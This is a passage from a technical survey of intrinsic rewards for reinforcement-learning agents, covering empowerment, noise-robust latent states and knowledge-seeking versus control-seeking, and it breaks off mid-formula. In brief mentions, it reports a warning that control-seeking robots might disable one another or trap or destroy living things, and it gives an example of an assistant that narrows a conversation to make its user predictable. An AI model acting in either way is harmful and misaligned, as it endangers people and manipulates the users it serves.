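When outcomes are random, the best mixture of actions isn't obvious. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, use the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find it:

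1. Start with any mixture $p(a)$ that includes every action.
2. Calculate how often each outcome occurs under this mixture, $p(s')=\sum_a p(a)\,p(s'\mid a)$.
3. Give each action a score for how distinctive its results are, $d(a)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s'\mid a)\,\|\,p(s')\big)$.
4. Multiply each $p(a)$ by $2^{d(a)}$ and rescale the mixture so that it adds up to 1.
5. Return to step 2 until the estimate of empowerment, the average score, barely changes.

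Suppose the TV has two buttons that do the same thing. If each button and doing nothing all have probability 1/3, the screen stays blank a third of the time. Doing nothing scores $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits, each button scores 0.58 bits, and the average is 0.92 bits. The fourth step triples the weight of doing nothing and multiplies the weight of each button by 1.5. After rescaling, the probabilities are 1/2 for doing nothing and 1/4 for each button. All three actions now score exactly 1 bit, so the algorithm has finished. The agent would have the same 1 bit of control with only one button.

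To compute empowerment over several steps, the algorithm treats each sequence of actions as a single action, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the procedure as too computationally intensive, even for a single state, for a robot that has to decide as it acts.

### Estimates from an inverse model

A cheaper method trains an inverse model to guess the agent's action, as the Intrinsic Curiosity Module does. If the policy is $\pi$ and the inverse model gives the probability $q(a\mid s,s')$, then

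$$\mathbb E\big[\log q(a\mid s,s')-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]\ \le\ I_\pi(A;S'\mid s)\ \le\ \mathcal E(s).$$

The left side is a variational lower bound, so training can raise it towards the true value but, on average, not above it. Mohamed and Rezende estimated empowerment this way in 2015. The agent receives more reward the better the inverse model identifies its action, unlike in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module.

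The gap in the first inequality comes from errors in the inverse model. The gap in the second appears when the policy's mixture of actions isn't the best one, as when the agent chose among the three TV actions with equal probability and reached 0.92 bits instead of 1. Belikov calls the middle quantity on-policy empowerment.

The first gap can be large. On the panel with faulty wiring, a well-trained inverse model recovers the full 0.64 bits. If the model is instead overconfident and gives the button next to the lit lamp a probability of 97%, the estimate falls to about −0.02 bits. This is slightly below the value for no influence, even though the agent has real influence there.

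A world model makes it possible to estimate control in imagination, because the latent prior supplies a next state for any action. If the latent state has a single discrete variable, the agent doesn't need an inverse model. With $N$ equally likely actions,

$$I(A;z'\mid h)=H\Big(\frac1N\sum_a p(z'\mid h,a)\Big)-\frac1N\sum_a H\big(p(z'\mid h,a)\big),$$

where $h$ summarises the history before the action. This is the formula that MAX uses for information gain, with actions in place of ensemble members.

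### Continuous states and the size of the noise

For continuous states, mutual information can be infinite. Suppose the next state is the action plus some noise, both normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_n$. The mutual information is

$$I=\tfrac12\log_2\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_n^2}\Big).$$

With $\sigma_a=1$ and $\sigma_n=0.1$ this is 3.33 bits. Halving the noise raises it to 4.32 bits, and as the noise approaches zero the value grows without limit. Widening the range of actions has the same effect, so Belikov recommends limiting the range and adding noise.

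*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) follows both recommendations. It approximates the effect of actions by a linear function, adds sensor noise to keep capacity finite, and divides a fixed total of action strength among the directions in which the state can move, with more going to directions where actions have more effect. It also specifies which components of the future state count toward empowerment, whereas in an agent with latent states the encoder determines this.

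Adding a fixed amount of noise to a latent code makes the empowerment estimate depend on the code's scale. If the encoder doubles all its outputs during training, the estimate rises by about 1 bit for each direction the agent controls well, even though the agent has no more control over the world than before.

### Potential and effective empowerment

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, separate two quantities that researchers often call by the same name. Both use skills instead of fixed sequences of actions. A skill $z$ is a way of behaving that can react to events, such as walking to a particular door. Effective empowerment is the information that the future state $S_+$ carries about which skill the agent chose, under a given set of skills $\pi$. Potential empowerment is the most that any set of skills could achieve from the same starting state:

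$$\mathcal E_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s_0)=I^\pi(Z;S_+\mid s_0),\qquad \mathcal E_{\text{pot}}(s_0)=\max_\pi I^\pi(Z;S_+\mid s_0).$$

For example, a hiker who seeks high potential empowerment climbs to the summit, from which many trails lead down, and stays there, while a hiker who maximises effective empowerment from the summit walks down a different trail each time. Most methods that learn skills without a reward maximise effective empowerment. High effective empowerment at a state is also evidence that its potential empowerment is high.

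Earlier researchers noticed that highly empowered states tend to be central, and Salge and colleagues conjectured that seeking empowerment helps with a wide range of goals. Ji and colleagues prove a version of each claim. States with high potential empowerment lie at the centre of what the agent can reach, with centrality measured by how distinguishable the possible futures are. In worlds with finitely many states, potential empowerment is also a lower bound on how much an agent starting there can adapt to an unknown reward, as long as the possible rewards favour no state over another.

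Both conditions matter. Ji and colleagues show that with continuous states and rewards, empowerment can be arbitrarily large while the ability to adapt is arbitrarily small. For example, a dial with 1,024 distinguishable settings gives 10 bits of empowerment, but if the whole dial covers a millimetre and the reward changes smoothly over metres, the best setting is hardly better than the worst. If the likely tasks concern only some parts of the world, an empowered state may not help with them at all, just as control over the lamps doesn't help with a task about the TV.

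### Measuring potential control from recorded data

Older estimators need an agent to try out its skills in the environment. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns potential empowerment from stored transitions collected by another, unknown policy. The transitions don't include that policy's goals, so the method defines 50 skills and estimates where each would lead.

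For each skill, two networks estimate the probability of visiting any later state. They learn this recursively from single transitions, treating the future after a step as a mixture of the current state, with weight $1-\gamma$, and the future from the next state, with weight $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the predicted states are about 100 steps ahead on average. The networks encode states in a 256-dimensional latent space, where a state is more probable the closer its code is to the skill's predicted position. At the same time, the skills change so that their futures become easier to tell apart, with a penalty for straying far from the recorded actions. The empowerment estimate is the information that a sampled future code gives about the skill.

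The continuous-state problem also arises here. Without noise, two skills with almost identical paths count as perfectly distinguishable, and every state's empowerment soon reaches the maximum for 50 skills, about 5.6 bits. Garg and colleagues add a little random noise to the actions so that nearby futures overlap.

Nobody can calculate the true empowerment in such environments, so the researchers checked whether the estimates looked sensible. In a maze, estimated empowerment was highest at corridor junctions and low in dead ends. It collapsed at the entrances of teleporters that sent the agent to a random place. When a simulated four-legged robot played with a ball, the estimate rose as the robot approached the ball, dropped when it kicked the ball away, and rose again when it caught up. Four older estimators adapted to recorded data did not produce comparable patterns. One reached its maximum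 almost everywhere, and another was almost unbounded.

An action can reduce an agent's empowerment and still be necessary for its task. In one environment, a robot arm's estimated empowerment fell when it lifted a block, because the gripper had to stay closed, which left the arm fewer options. The arm could not skip this stage because its task was to move the block.

### Fixed scripts and feedback

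The original definition considers only sequences of actions that the agent fixes in advance. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, call this open-loop empowerment and show a case where it fails. In their Windy Bridge, a narrow bridge connects a small area with a large open one. Water on both sides is deadly, and the wind replaces 30% of moves with a random step. Most fixed sequences end in the water, so open-loop empowerment is lower on the bridge than in the small area, and an agent that always moves towards higher empowerment never crosses.

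A real agent would see that the wind had pushed it and correct its course. Process empowerment therefore replaces the script with policies that respond to each new state, and measures

$$\mathcal E_{\text{proc}}(s_0)=\max_{\pi}\ I\big(S_{T+1};\,S_{1:T},A_{0:T}\mid s_0\big).$$

An extended Blahut–Arimoto algorithm adjusts the policy for each step in turn. With feedback, the value rises steadily across the bridge, and the agent can find its way over. The values with and without feedback are equal in worlds without randomness, and the gap between them widens as the wind gets stronger.

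The formula counts the intermediate states $S_{1:T}$ together with the actions, which brings back the noisy-TV problem. Suppose each picture stays on the screen until the next press. Over two steps, the agent can press once, look at the picture and then do nothing. The intermediate picture then determines the final one. Including the blank screen, there are 257 possible endings, so process empowerment is $\log_2 257\approx8.01$ bits, although the agent cannot choose which picture appears. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes noise from the environment. They suggest removing the intermediate states from the logarithm to isolate the effect of the actions, but kept them because the algorithm needs this form.

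When actions can respond to events, even the plain mutual information between actions and outcomes can overstate an agent's influence. In an example from Belikov, a dealer stacks random cards on a table, and a robot waves left when a card is red and right when it is black. Every wave can then be worked out from the stack, so the mutual information is 1 bit per card, although the robot had no influence on the cards.

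*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses directed information, which counts only what actions add to the prediction of later states, given the states so far. The robot with the cards then scores zero. For two steps in the room, if each button on the panel lights one lamp and turns the others off, the three measures give:

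| Measure | Panel | TV |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop, final state only | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Process empowerment | 2 bits | 8.01 bits |
| Directed information, both states | 4 bits | 1.99 bits |

Directed information allows for feedback and still ranks the panel above the TV. Its values are larger than the open-loop ones because it counts the agent's influence on both states.

### Information Capture

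Empowerment measures how many different futures an agent could bring about. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) propose almost the opposite sign of control, a world that stays in few states because the agent has made it predictable. Their method, Intrinsic Control via Information Capture, aims to minimise the entropy of the latent states the agent believes the world passes through.

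The average of the agent's beliefs over an episode can have high entropy because the agent does not know the current state or because the state keeps changing. To lower the entropy, the agent has to find out the state and then stop it from changing. In the paper's illustration, the agent looks for a goat that has wandered out of view and builds a fence around it.

In the room, an agent that keeps pressing the TV button spreads its latent states over 256 pictures, which gives an entropy of 8 bits, while an agent that leaves the TV alone keeps the entropy at zero. If the latent state includes a belief about the picture behind the curtain, one look reduces the uncertainty from 8 bits to zero. This objective therefore discourages the agent from triggering noise but still rewards a look behind the curtain.

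An agent that minimises only the surprise of its observations can succeed by hiding somewhere uneventful. Using the latent state should prevent this, because a good world model tracks moving things that are out of sight.

The actual reward differs from the stated objective. Let $q_t$ be the current belief, the latent posterior, and $\bar q_t$ the average of all beliefs in the episode so far. The reward is

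$$r_t=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,\bar q_t)=\mathbb E_{q_t}\big[\log\bar q_t(z)-\log q_t(z)\big].$$

The first term of the reward favours familiar latent states. The second is the entropy of the current belief, which Rhinehart and colleagues include to encourage exploration. But the reward reaches its maximum of zero whenever the belief stays the same, even if the agent remains just as ignorant. The agent therefore has no reason to look at hidden parts of its environment, since looking would change its belief. It may still have a reason to act on things that move, because its beliefs about them may keep changing until it intervenes.

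The tests all used such things. In the two-room world, the agent could see only a small area around it. One room was empty, and the other contained moving particles that the agent could stop. In a 3D room it could catch a bouncing box, and in a Doom arena it could turn and shoot at approaching monsters. None of the agents received a task reward except the Doom "expert" used for comparison. The results average three training runs of 50 episodes each:

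| Reward | Particles stopped | Particles stopped, large version | Time box captured | Monsters killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Capture | 95% | 58% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Familiar latent states plus posterior–prior divergence | 92% | 67% | 84% | 0.0 |
| Familiar latent states alone | 50% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Posterior–prior divergence alone | 0% | 26% | 57% | 0.2 |
| Low surprise in observations | 25% | 11% | 46% | 7.6 |
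| Empowerment, estimated from images | 0% | 0% | 49% | 16.2 |
| Random actions | 61% | 27% | 54% | 14.2 |
| Expert with privileged information | 98% | 89% | 95% | 28.0 |

Information Capture was the only method that did well in every environment, and in Doom it matched an agent trained on the game's own reward. The agent rewarded for the divergence between posterior and prior looked for the moving objects and watched them without interfering. In Doom it kept a nearby monster in the centre of its view, as it might have watched a noisy TV. The agent that minimised surprise in its observations often hid in the empty room, away from the particles.

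Empowerment may have scored low because the method estimated control from the current image, which does not show objects elsewhere. The test therefore provides little evidence about empowerment computed on a latent state with memory.

In every environment the agent could also stop or remove the source of unpredictability, so none contained noise that can't be switched off. An agent facing such noise could only look away, and even that wouldn't help if its latent state continued to represent the noise. Rhinehart and colleagues also warn that, outside a simulation, several robots with this objective might try to disable one another, and that such an agent might learn to trap or destroy living things near it.

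### A model before control

An agent can only value control that its model already represents. If the world model's training data never included the panel in use, the model may predict the same next latent state for all four buttons. The estimated empowerment is then zero, and the agent gets no incentive to press any of them. Even if the buttons do have different effects, the agent discovers this only by accident or with the help of another reward.

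Information Capture has the same weakness and deals with it by training two policies. One explores where an ensemble of latent dynamics models disagrees, and the other seeks control. The world model learns from the experience of both, so the control policy's success depends partly on a curiosity reward like the one in Plan2Explore.

### Comfortable spots and short horizons

Empowerment doesn't fade, so nothing drives the agent away from a place where it already has plenty of control. Belikov compares this to a person who can't stop playing a video game, and expects an agent to get stuck on any controllable object with many states. He suggests giving the agent a limited supply of energy. As the energy runs low, the agent's movements become unreliable and its empowerment falls, so it has to leave the object and recharge.

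One such experiment gives limited support to that idea. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) put agents with limited energy in a 5-by-5 grid with food in two opposite corners. The food came and went, and an agent had to be at a corner to check whether food was there. They computed empowerment on the agent's location, energy and beliefs about the food. The empowerment agent went to one food source and explored a little around it. Another agent, rewarded for the variety of its future actions, travelled regularly between the two sources.

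The horizon explains at least part of this. The empowerment agent looked five steps ahead, but the food sources were eight moves apart, so at one source it could not take the other into account. With five possible actions, five steps allow 3,125 sequences and ten steps allow almost 9.8 million. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did not try ten steps because that would have taken too much computation.

A short horizon can also hide control completely. Belikov describes a device that takes two binary inputs in sequence and then shows 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. The first input has no visible effect. If the agent chooses at random and remembers only what it sees, it can't predict the result from the second input either. The one-step values add up to 0 bits, but over two steps the agent fully controls the result, which counts as 1 bit.

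Empowerment used as an ordinary reward could keep the agent from leaving a state where it is high. Garg and colleagues instead train a network to predict the highest empowerment reached anywhere on a trajectory. Actions that lead to a high-empowerment state, such as a junction, earn credit, and so do actions that lead away from it, because the peak is still part of the trajectory. The empowerment bonus fades to zero over the first half of training.

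The researchers added this bonus to an agent that had to reach distant goals with sparse rewards. With the bonus, the agent learned faster and performed better in five of the nine combinations of task and dataset, and did about equally well in the others. The bonus also improved an agent with an RND reward in three of the four environments.

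## What the latent state keeps and what it drops

An agent can resist a noisy TV in two ways. It can keep the noise in its latent state and use a reward that fades for noise, such as information gain or learning progress. Or its encoder can leave the noise out, so that even plain prediction error gives no reward for it. The world model then doesn't have to represent the noise, but the encoder may also drop something the agent will later need.

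### Four kinds of information

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) sorts what an agent observes by whether the agent can influence it and whether it affects the reward. In the paper's example, someone opens a curtain to let in as much sunlight as possible. The person can influence both the curtain and a bird that is scared away when it opens, but only the curtain affects how much sunlight gets in. The sunny weather also affects the sunlight, but the person can't influence it. A plane crossing the sky is outside the person's influence and doesn't affect the reward.

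| | Affects the reward | Doesn't affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Curtain | Bird |
| Uncontrollable | Weather | Plane |

The weather changes how much light comes in, but opening the curtain is best in any weather, so the person can ignore it. More generally, let $x$ be what the agent can influence and $y$ something that evolves on its own and has no effect on $x$. The agent can ignore $y$ if the reward is a sum,

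$$r=r_x(x)+r_y(y),$$

because its actions can't change $r_y$.

Traffic lights and wind don't meet this condition, and an agent needs to know about both even though it can't control them. Driving across a junction is good on green and bad on red, which no sum of separate terms can express. Wind fails the condition for a sailing boat because it changes where the boat goes.

### Recovering only the controllable state

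Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, describe someone walking past a pond with ducks on it. They split the state of the world into a controllable part $s$, the walker's position, and an "exogenous" part $\xi$, the ducks, and assume that the two evolve independently:

$$T(s',\xi'\mid s,\xi,a)=T(s'\mid s,a)\,T_\xi(\xi'\mid\xi).$$

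They also assume that each image contains enough information to identify both parts.

Their algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), keeps a list of action sequences, or paths. At each time step it extends every path by every possible action, tries the extended paths at random, and trains a classifier to predict from the final image which path the agent took. If two paths end at the same position, the classifier can't distinguish them, because the ducks move the same way whichever path the agent takes. PPE deletes one of them. In the end it has one path to each reachable position.

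With $S$ controllable states, $A$ actions and $H$ time steps, the number of episodes this takes grows as

$$S^2A^2H\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal F|SAH}{\delta},$$

where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate classifiers and $\delta$ the accepted probability of failure. The number of possible duck arrangements doesn't appear. The guarantee requires the controllable part to be nearly deterministic.

Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a simulated combination lock with ten actions per step, where one wrong action rules out any reward. They mixed random bits that the agent couldn't influence into its observations. PPE solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. An agent with an RND bonus solved only the two shortest, and an agent using one-step inverse dynamics solved none.

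They also prove that the agent loses nothing by ignoring $\xi$ while it explores. Its actions can't change the ducks, so paths that reach every position are enough to explore the whole environment. If a later task depends on $\xi$, the agent can reuse these paths to train a policy on the full images. An exploration reward can therefore ignore the traffic light, even when the driving policy has to respond to it.

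### Predicting the first of several actions

Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, learn the controllable state without relying on fixed scripts. Their method, AC-State, trains an encoder $f$ to help predict the first action on the way from one observation to another $k$ steps later:

$$\mathcal L=-\log p\big(a_t\mid f(x_t),f(x_{t+k}),k\big).$$

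Among the encoders that minimise this loss, AC-State searches for the one with the fewest latent states. In practice, it approximates this by penalising the information in the code and using a limited set of discrete codes. Without such a bottleneck, the encoder could copy the whole image.

Predicting actions from single steps isn't enough to make an encoder distinguish every place. Suppose a corridor has six places in a row, and the encoder gives them the codes A, B, C, A, B, C. A move from A to B, B to C or C to A must have been to the right, and the reverse moves to the left. An unchanged code means the agent walked into a wall, the left one if the code is A and the right one if it is C. A one-step inverse model can therefore identify every action with only three codes. An agent that explores by looking for new codes would have seen them all after three places. Over three steps, however,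 going from A to A could mean moving right from the first place to the fourth or left from the fourth to the first. Predicting actions over three steps therefore favors an encoder that gives these two places different codes.

In a test with a real robot arm that moved between nine positions, AC-State recovered all nine from 14,000 images that also showed a TV, flashing lights and people moving in the background. The one-step model merged three of the positions. In another test, each image showed nine mazes with a figure in each, and the agent controlled one figure. AC-State learned that figure's position almost perfectly from 3,000 samples and ignored the other eight figures. When a third of the actions sent the figure back to the start, random exploration reached at most 25% of the maze, while an agent that set out for rarely visited latent states reached all of it.

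Lamb and colleagues prove that no code coarser than the true controllable state can minimise the loss if there are finitely many controllable states, transitions between them are deterministic, and the agent can get from any state to any other. These assumptions exclude continuous control and irreversible damage. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) gives a simple case in which AC-State still merges states that the agent needs to distinguish, and shows that adding a model that predicts the next latent state fixes the problem.

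The actions in the training data must not depend on the noise either. Suppose an agent presses the left button whenever a clock on the wall shows an even minute. The inverse model can then predict the action from the clock, so training favors an encoder that keeps the clock. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) removes this kind of confounding by choosing actions at random. Curious agents are particularly prone to this confounding because they react to whatever they find novel. In the maze, AC-State began each trip with one random action and trained only on predicting that action.

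These guarantees don't cover a TV that the agent can switch on. *CIG* (2026) includes a maze in which one action recolours the walls at random. The agent controls when the colours change but not what they become, so they are neither exogenous nor deterministic. An inverse model may even keep the colours as evidence that the agent acted.

### Empowerment and reward as training signals

Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2022), in *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL*, use empowerment to train the latent state as well as the policy. Their method, InfoPower, maximises the information that the latent state $Z_t$ carries about the image. It also requires $Z_t$ to make the last action predictable, $I(A_{t-1};Z_t\mid Z_{t-1})$, help predict the reward, and be easy to forecast, each to at least a set minimum. The action term favours whatever the agent controls,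 and the reward term can preserve things that the agent doesn't control but that affect its reward, such as a traffic light.

The tests used simulated robots in front of natural videos, some of which showed a similar robot that the agent didn't control. InfoPower scored up to 20% higher than the alternatives after a million steps. Removing empowerment from the policy's objective slowed early learning, especially in tasks with sparse rewards. These agents had a task reward throughout, so the tests don't show how the code would develop without one.

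Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove that a code containing only the controllable part of the world maximizes the action term. They present this as proof that the action term alone recovers that part, but a code that also contains the video reaches the same maximum, so excluding the video depends on the limited size of the code.

Denoised MDPs divide the latent state of a Dreamer-style model into three parts. The part $x$ is for what is controllable and relevant. The part $y$ evolves independently of the actions and adds its own reward, while $z$ can depend on everything but affects neither the reward nor the other parts. All three help reconstruct the image, but the policy receives only $x$. The training loss is

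$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{recon}}+\alpha\big(\mathrm{KL}_x+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_y+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_z\big),\qquad 0<\beta\le 1,$$

where each KL term is the divergence between posterior and prior for that part, and $\mathcal L_{\text{recon}}$ covers both image and reward. With $\beta$ below 1, storing a moving background in $y$ costs less than storing it in $x$.

Wang and colleagues added camera movement to one robot task. The signal part of an earlier method, Task Informed Abstractions, still contained the movement, while $x$ contained only the robot's position. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) later compared methods under visual distraction and found that Denoised MDPs performed only moderately well, with results that varied a lot.

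An agent without a task reward can't use the three-part version as it stands. If the reward is always zero, $z$ can hold everything and $x$ can be empty. An intrinsic reward would bring back the original problem. If the agent is rewarded for prediction error, noise from a TV it can switch on is both controllable and relevant to the reward, so it belongs in $x$. A simpler version without $z$ avoids an empty $x$ by keeping everything the agent can control.

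The table shows what each method is designed to keep. Bisimulation, which needs a task reward, gives two states the same code when they lead to the same future rewards.

| Method | Curtain | Bird | Traffic light | Plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Multi-step inverse model | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | Drops |
| Bisimulation | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | Drops |
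| InfoPower | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Drops |
| Denoised MDP, three parts | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | Drops |

The three-part Denoised MDP keeps the traffic light only because the light's effect on the reward isn't additive. It would drop the weather.

### The cost of dropping the traffic light

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested a small version of the traffic-light case. Each image was 12 by 12 pixels. A patch in one corner was randomly on or off at every step, while the rest of the image changed predictably. The agent earned a point if its action matched the patch.

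Pendharkar's experiment centred on joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which train an encoder by predicting future latent codes instead of images. Pendharkar checked whether a simple classifier could read the patch from the code. It was right 51% of the time, about as often as guessing. Giving the model the actions, or training it to infer them, raised this only to 52%. Training with a reward-prediction loss or with image reconstruction raised it to 100%.

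Increasing the code's size from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised the plain JEPA's accuracy only from 51% to 56%. Reward labels helped much more, with accuracy reaching 77% when 2% of the transitions were labeled. An agent could therefore explore with a code that omits the patch and retrain its encoder once it has a task, provided it has stored the images and not just their codes.

These were small artificial worlds with three runs per condition. The patch was as unpredictable as possible, whereas a real traffic light stays the same for many steps. When Pendharkar made the patch more persistent, the JEPA began to keep it. Training an inverse model doesn't reward keeping the light, however predictable it is, as long as the agent's actions don't depend on it.

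Some designs keep uncontrollable factors in a separate part of the model. Pan, Zhu and colleagues developed Iso-Dream with driving in mind. This world model has one branch for what the agent controls and another for what it doesn't. *CF-JEPA* (2026) also splits the latent state but plans only with the controllable part. This protects the plan from changes in the background, but a plan that has to respond to a traffic light would also need the other part.

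### When code and reward learn together

An encoder that changes during exploration can create false novelty. A simple way to reward novelty is to count visits to discrete latent states and give a bonus, often $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits. Suppose the encoder also records a flickering background with 256 equally likely patterns. It then splits each place into 256 latent states, each with 1/256 of the visits. The bonus for the same place is 16 times as high as it should be, since $\sqrt{256}=16$. Efroni and colleagues tested a method that learns by telling real transitions from fake ones, and it lost most of its accuracy when they added exogenous noise. In theory, such a method can create a separate state for every combination of position and noise.

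Encoder drift can have a similar effect. If an update gives a familiar place a new code, its count restarts from zero. The agent can avoid this by re-encoding and recounting its stored observations after each update, but this takes extra computation.

A code can also collapse, so that different situations get the same latent state. A constant code makes the next latent state perfectly predictable, so the curiosity reward disappears before the agent has explored anything. Bisimulation has this problem when rewards are sparse, because all states appear to have the same future until the agent finds a reward. In the combination-lock test, the bisimulation agent failed at every length.

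One remedy is to stop the gradient, which prevents the error in one part of the model from changing another part. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module does this so that its encoder can't reduce the forward error by dropping information, and InDRiVE also uses stopped gradients. But the encoder's other losses still change it, so the reward can drift.

BYOL-Explore slows the drift with a target network, which is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. If the copy moves 1% of the way towards the current encoder at each update, it takes about 100 updates to reflect most of a sudden change. The copy doesn't rule out collapse, because an encoder that gave every input the same code would still have zero loss. BYOL-Explore's results on Atari's hard-exploration games show that this training can produce a useful code, but they don't separate the effect of the slow copy from the effect of stopping the gradient.

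Fixed random features did well in the tests by Burda and colleagues, and they can't drift or collapse during training. But a fixed encoder can't learn to leave out noise, and the switchable TV slowed those agents too.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) combined 24 intrinsic rewards with three ways of learning a representation and tested the resulting world models on later tasks. In visual tasks that combined several elements, rewarding novelty both within an episode and over the agent's lifetime worked best. The paper concludes that researchers should design the reward and the representation together.

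### What a small network cannot learn

Suppose the TV in the room shows a fixed cycle of a million pictures, each chosen at random from the 256. The cycle repeats exactly, but memorising it takes 8 million bits. A network that can store a million bits can learn at most an eighth of it. The rest behaves like noise for that network, although a larger network could learn it.

The learning-progress reward eventually fades here, but the ensemble-disagreement reward may not. Five small networks could each memorise a different eighth of the cycle, so their predictions for those pictures would keep differing. Forgetting could also bring the rewards back. If training on a second room overwrites what the model learned about the first, the agent can go back and make the same progress again.

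Limited capacity is a strong reason to keep noise out of the latent state. A reward unaffected by the TV's noise keeps the agent from watching it, but a model that reconstructs every image still uses capacity on any noise in view. Lamb and colleagues use the video game Link's Awakening to illustrate how much a model may be able to leave out. The 2019 remake played much like the 1993 original but took up 5.8 GB instead of 8 MB.

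*Learning Task Informed Abstractions* trained world models of three sizes, the largest four times the size of the smallest, to make a simulated cheetah run. Size made little difference when the background was plain. Capacity matters only when the model has more to represent than it can hold, so a method that removes noise may show little benefit in simple test worlds.

### What is worth learning

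With either approach, an agent can't tell which learnable things are useful. A robot with a box of blocks can be just as uncertain about how they scatter as about how they stack, so a reward for uncertainty doesn't favour building towers. *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* (Sancaktar, Piater and Martius, 2023) therefore adds a reward for order and symmetry to the model's epistemic uncertainty. With no task to do, the simulated robot built towers and other regular structures. It then did substantially better on assembly tasks that it hadn't practised.

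*SENSEI* (2025) uses a vision-language model to judge what is interesting. The model picks the more interesting image from each pair, and a smaller network learns a reward from these choices. The world model learns to predict that reward from its latent states, so the agent can also look for interesting situations in imagined futures. Once the agent reaches such a situation, a reward for epistemic uncertainty encourages it to try things out from there. In both test environments, SENSEI collected more task reward during exploration than Plan2Explore.

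Both methods add a preference from outside the agent's own uncertainty. A preference for regularity suits assembly but could be a poor guide to a task that requires taking things apart. A vision-language model covers more kinds of situation, but it may miss something useful that people rarely photograph or describe. Its preferences also depend on the latent state, since the agent can't predict interest in an object that the state leaves out.

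### An experiment to settle the dispute

Pendharkar's agents acted at random, so the experiment tests codes but not exploration. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* varied both reward and representation, but none of its three representation-learning methods specifically isolates what the agent controls. A better test would combine the two experiments in a small simulated town with locked gates, pigeons that the agent can scare, traffic lights, flickering billboards and a TV with a button.

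Four agents would explore the town without a task reward. Two would keep everything in their latent states, and two would keep only what they control. In each pair, one agent would get a reward for prediction error and the other for information gain. A fifth agent would use a split code, computing its exploration reward on the controllable part but giving its policy both parts. All five would have the same number of parameters and steps, and the researchers would repeat the experiment with several network sizes. Afterwards each agent would learn two delivery tasks, one with traffic lights on the route and one without, from the same small number of reward labels. It could also retrain its encoder on stored images.

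If the case for removal is right, the agent with a controllable-only code and a prediction-error reward should explore as widely as the agent with a full code and an information-gain reward, and more widely when the networks are small. It should also learn to stop at red lights from the few labels. If it gets stuck at the TV or keeps driving through red lights, the case for handling noise in the reward is stronger. If the split code does best on both tasks, the exploration reward and the policy need different parts of the latent state.

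## Knowledge-seeking and control-seeking compared in agents and in people

Learning how a device works usually gives an agent more control over it, and operating the device is often the best way to learn about it. But a reward for knowledge and a reward for control can in theory lead to completely different behaviour, and in experiments they often lead to different behaviour. Experiments have given conflicting results about which reward works best and which best describes people.

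### Knowledge without control, and control without knowledge

In *Prediction and Empowerment*, Csaky (2026) proves that an agent can identify a hidden fact of any size perfectly and still have no empowerment. In the imaginary room, if the curtain were open and all the buttons were dead, the agent would learn the 8 bits that identify the picture but couldn't change anything. Csaky also proves the reverse. If the curtain won't open but the lamp panel works, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment but learns nothing about the picture, however long it plays with the lamps.

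An agent can also predict well without learning. If it paints the hidden picture white without looking at it, it can predict the surface's color with zero error but never learns what the picture showed. Csaky's example is a language-model assistant that makes a user's next answer predictable by forcing the conversation into a narrow protocol, without finding out what the user wants.

These are extreme cases, and in many ordinary worlds one reward might still stand in for the other. Csaky derives a condition for this. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be scores between 0 and 1 for control and knowledge under a policy $\pi$. An agent that maximises control then falls short of the best possible knowledge score by at most

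$$\Omega=\max_\pi\big[J_1(\pi)-J_2(\pi)\big]-\min_\pi\big[J_1(\pi)-J_2(\pi)\big].$$

If the difference between the scores varies by no more than 0.1 across all available policies, the agent comes within 0.1 of the best knowledge score. It isn't enough for the scores to agree on the policy the agent ends up with. The paper is a single author's working draft, but this result takes only a few lines to check.

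Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, see a much closer link between knowledge and control. They argue that an accurate causal model necessarily increases an agent's empowerment, and that seeking empowerment leads to a more accurate model. They use a common definition of causation, on which X causes Y if changing X would change Y, so learning causes means learning what an intervention could achieve. But they accept that the moon causes the tides, although nobody can move the moon. A better model of the tides gives nobody control over them, so the link holds only for the parts of the world that an agent's actions can affect.

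The word "empowerment" also has two meanings in this dispute. The original definition uses the true effects of actions, which learning doesn't change. An agent has to estimate those effects from experience, and Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, call the resulting value "naive empowerment". In a world with $N$ states, their agents estimate the probability of reaching state $s'$ as

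$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{C_{s,a,s'}+1/N}{C_{s,a}+1},$$

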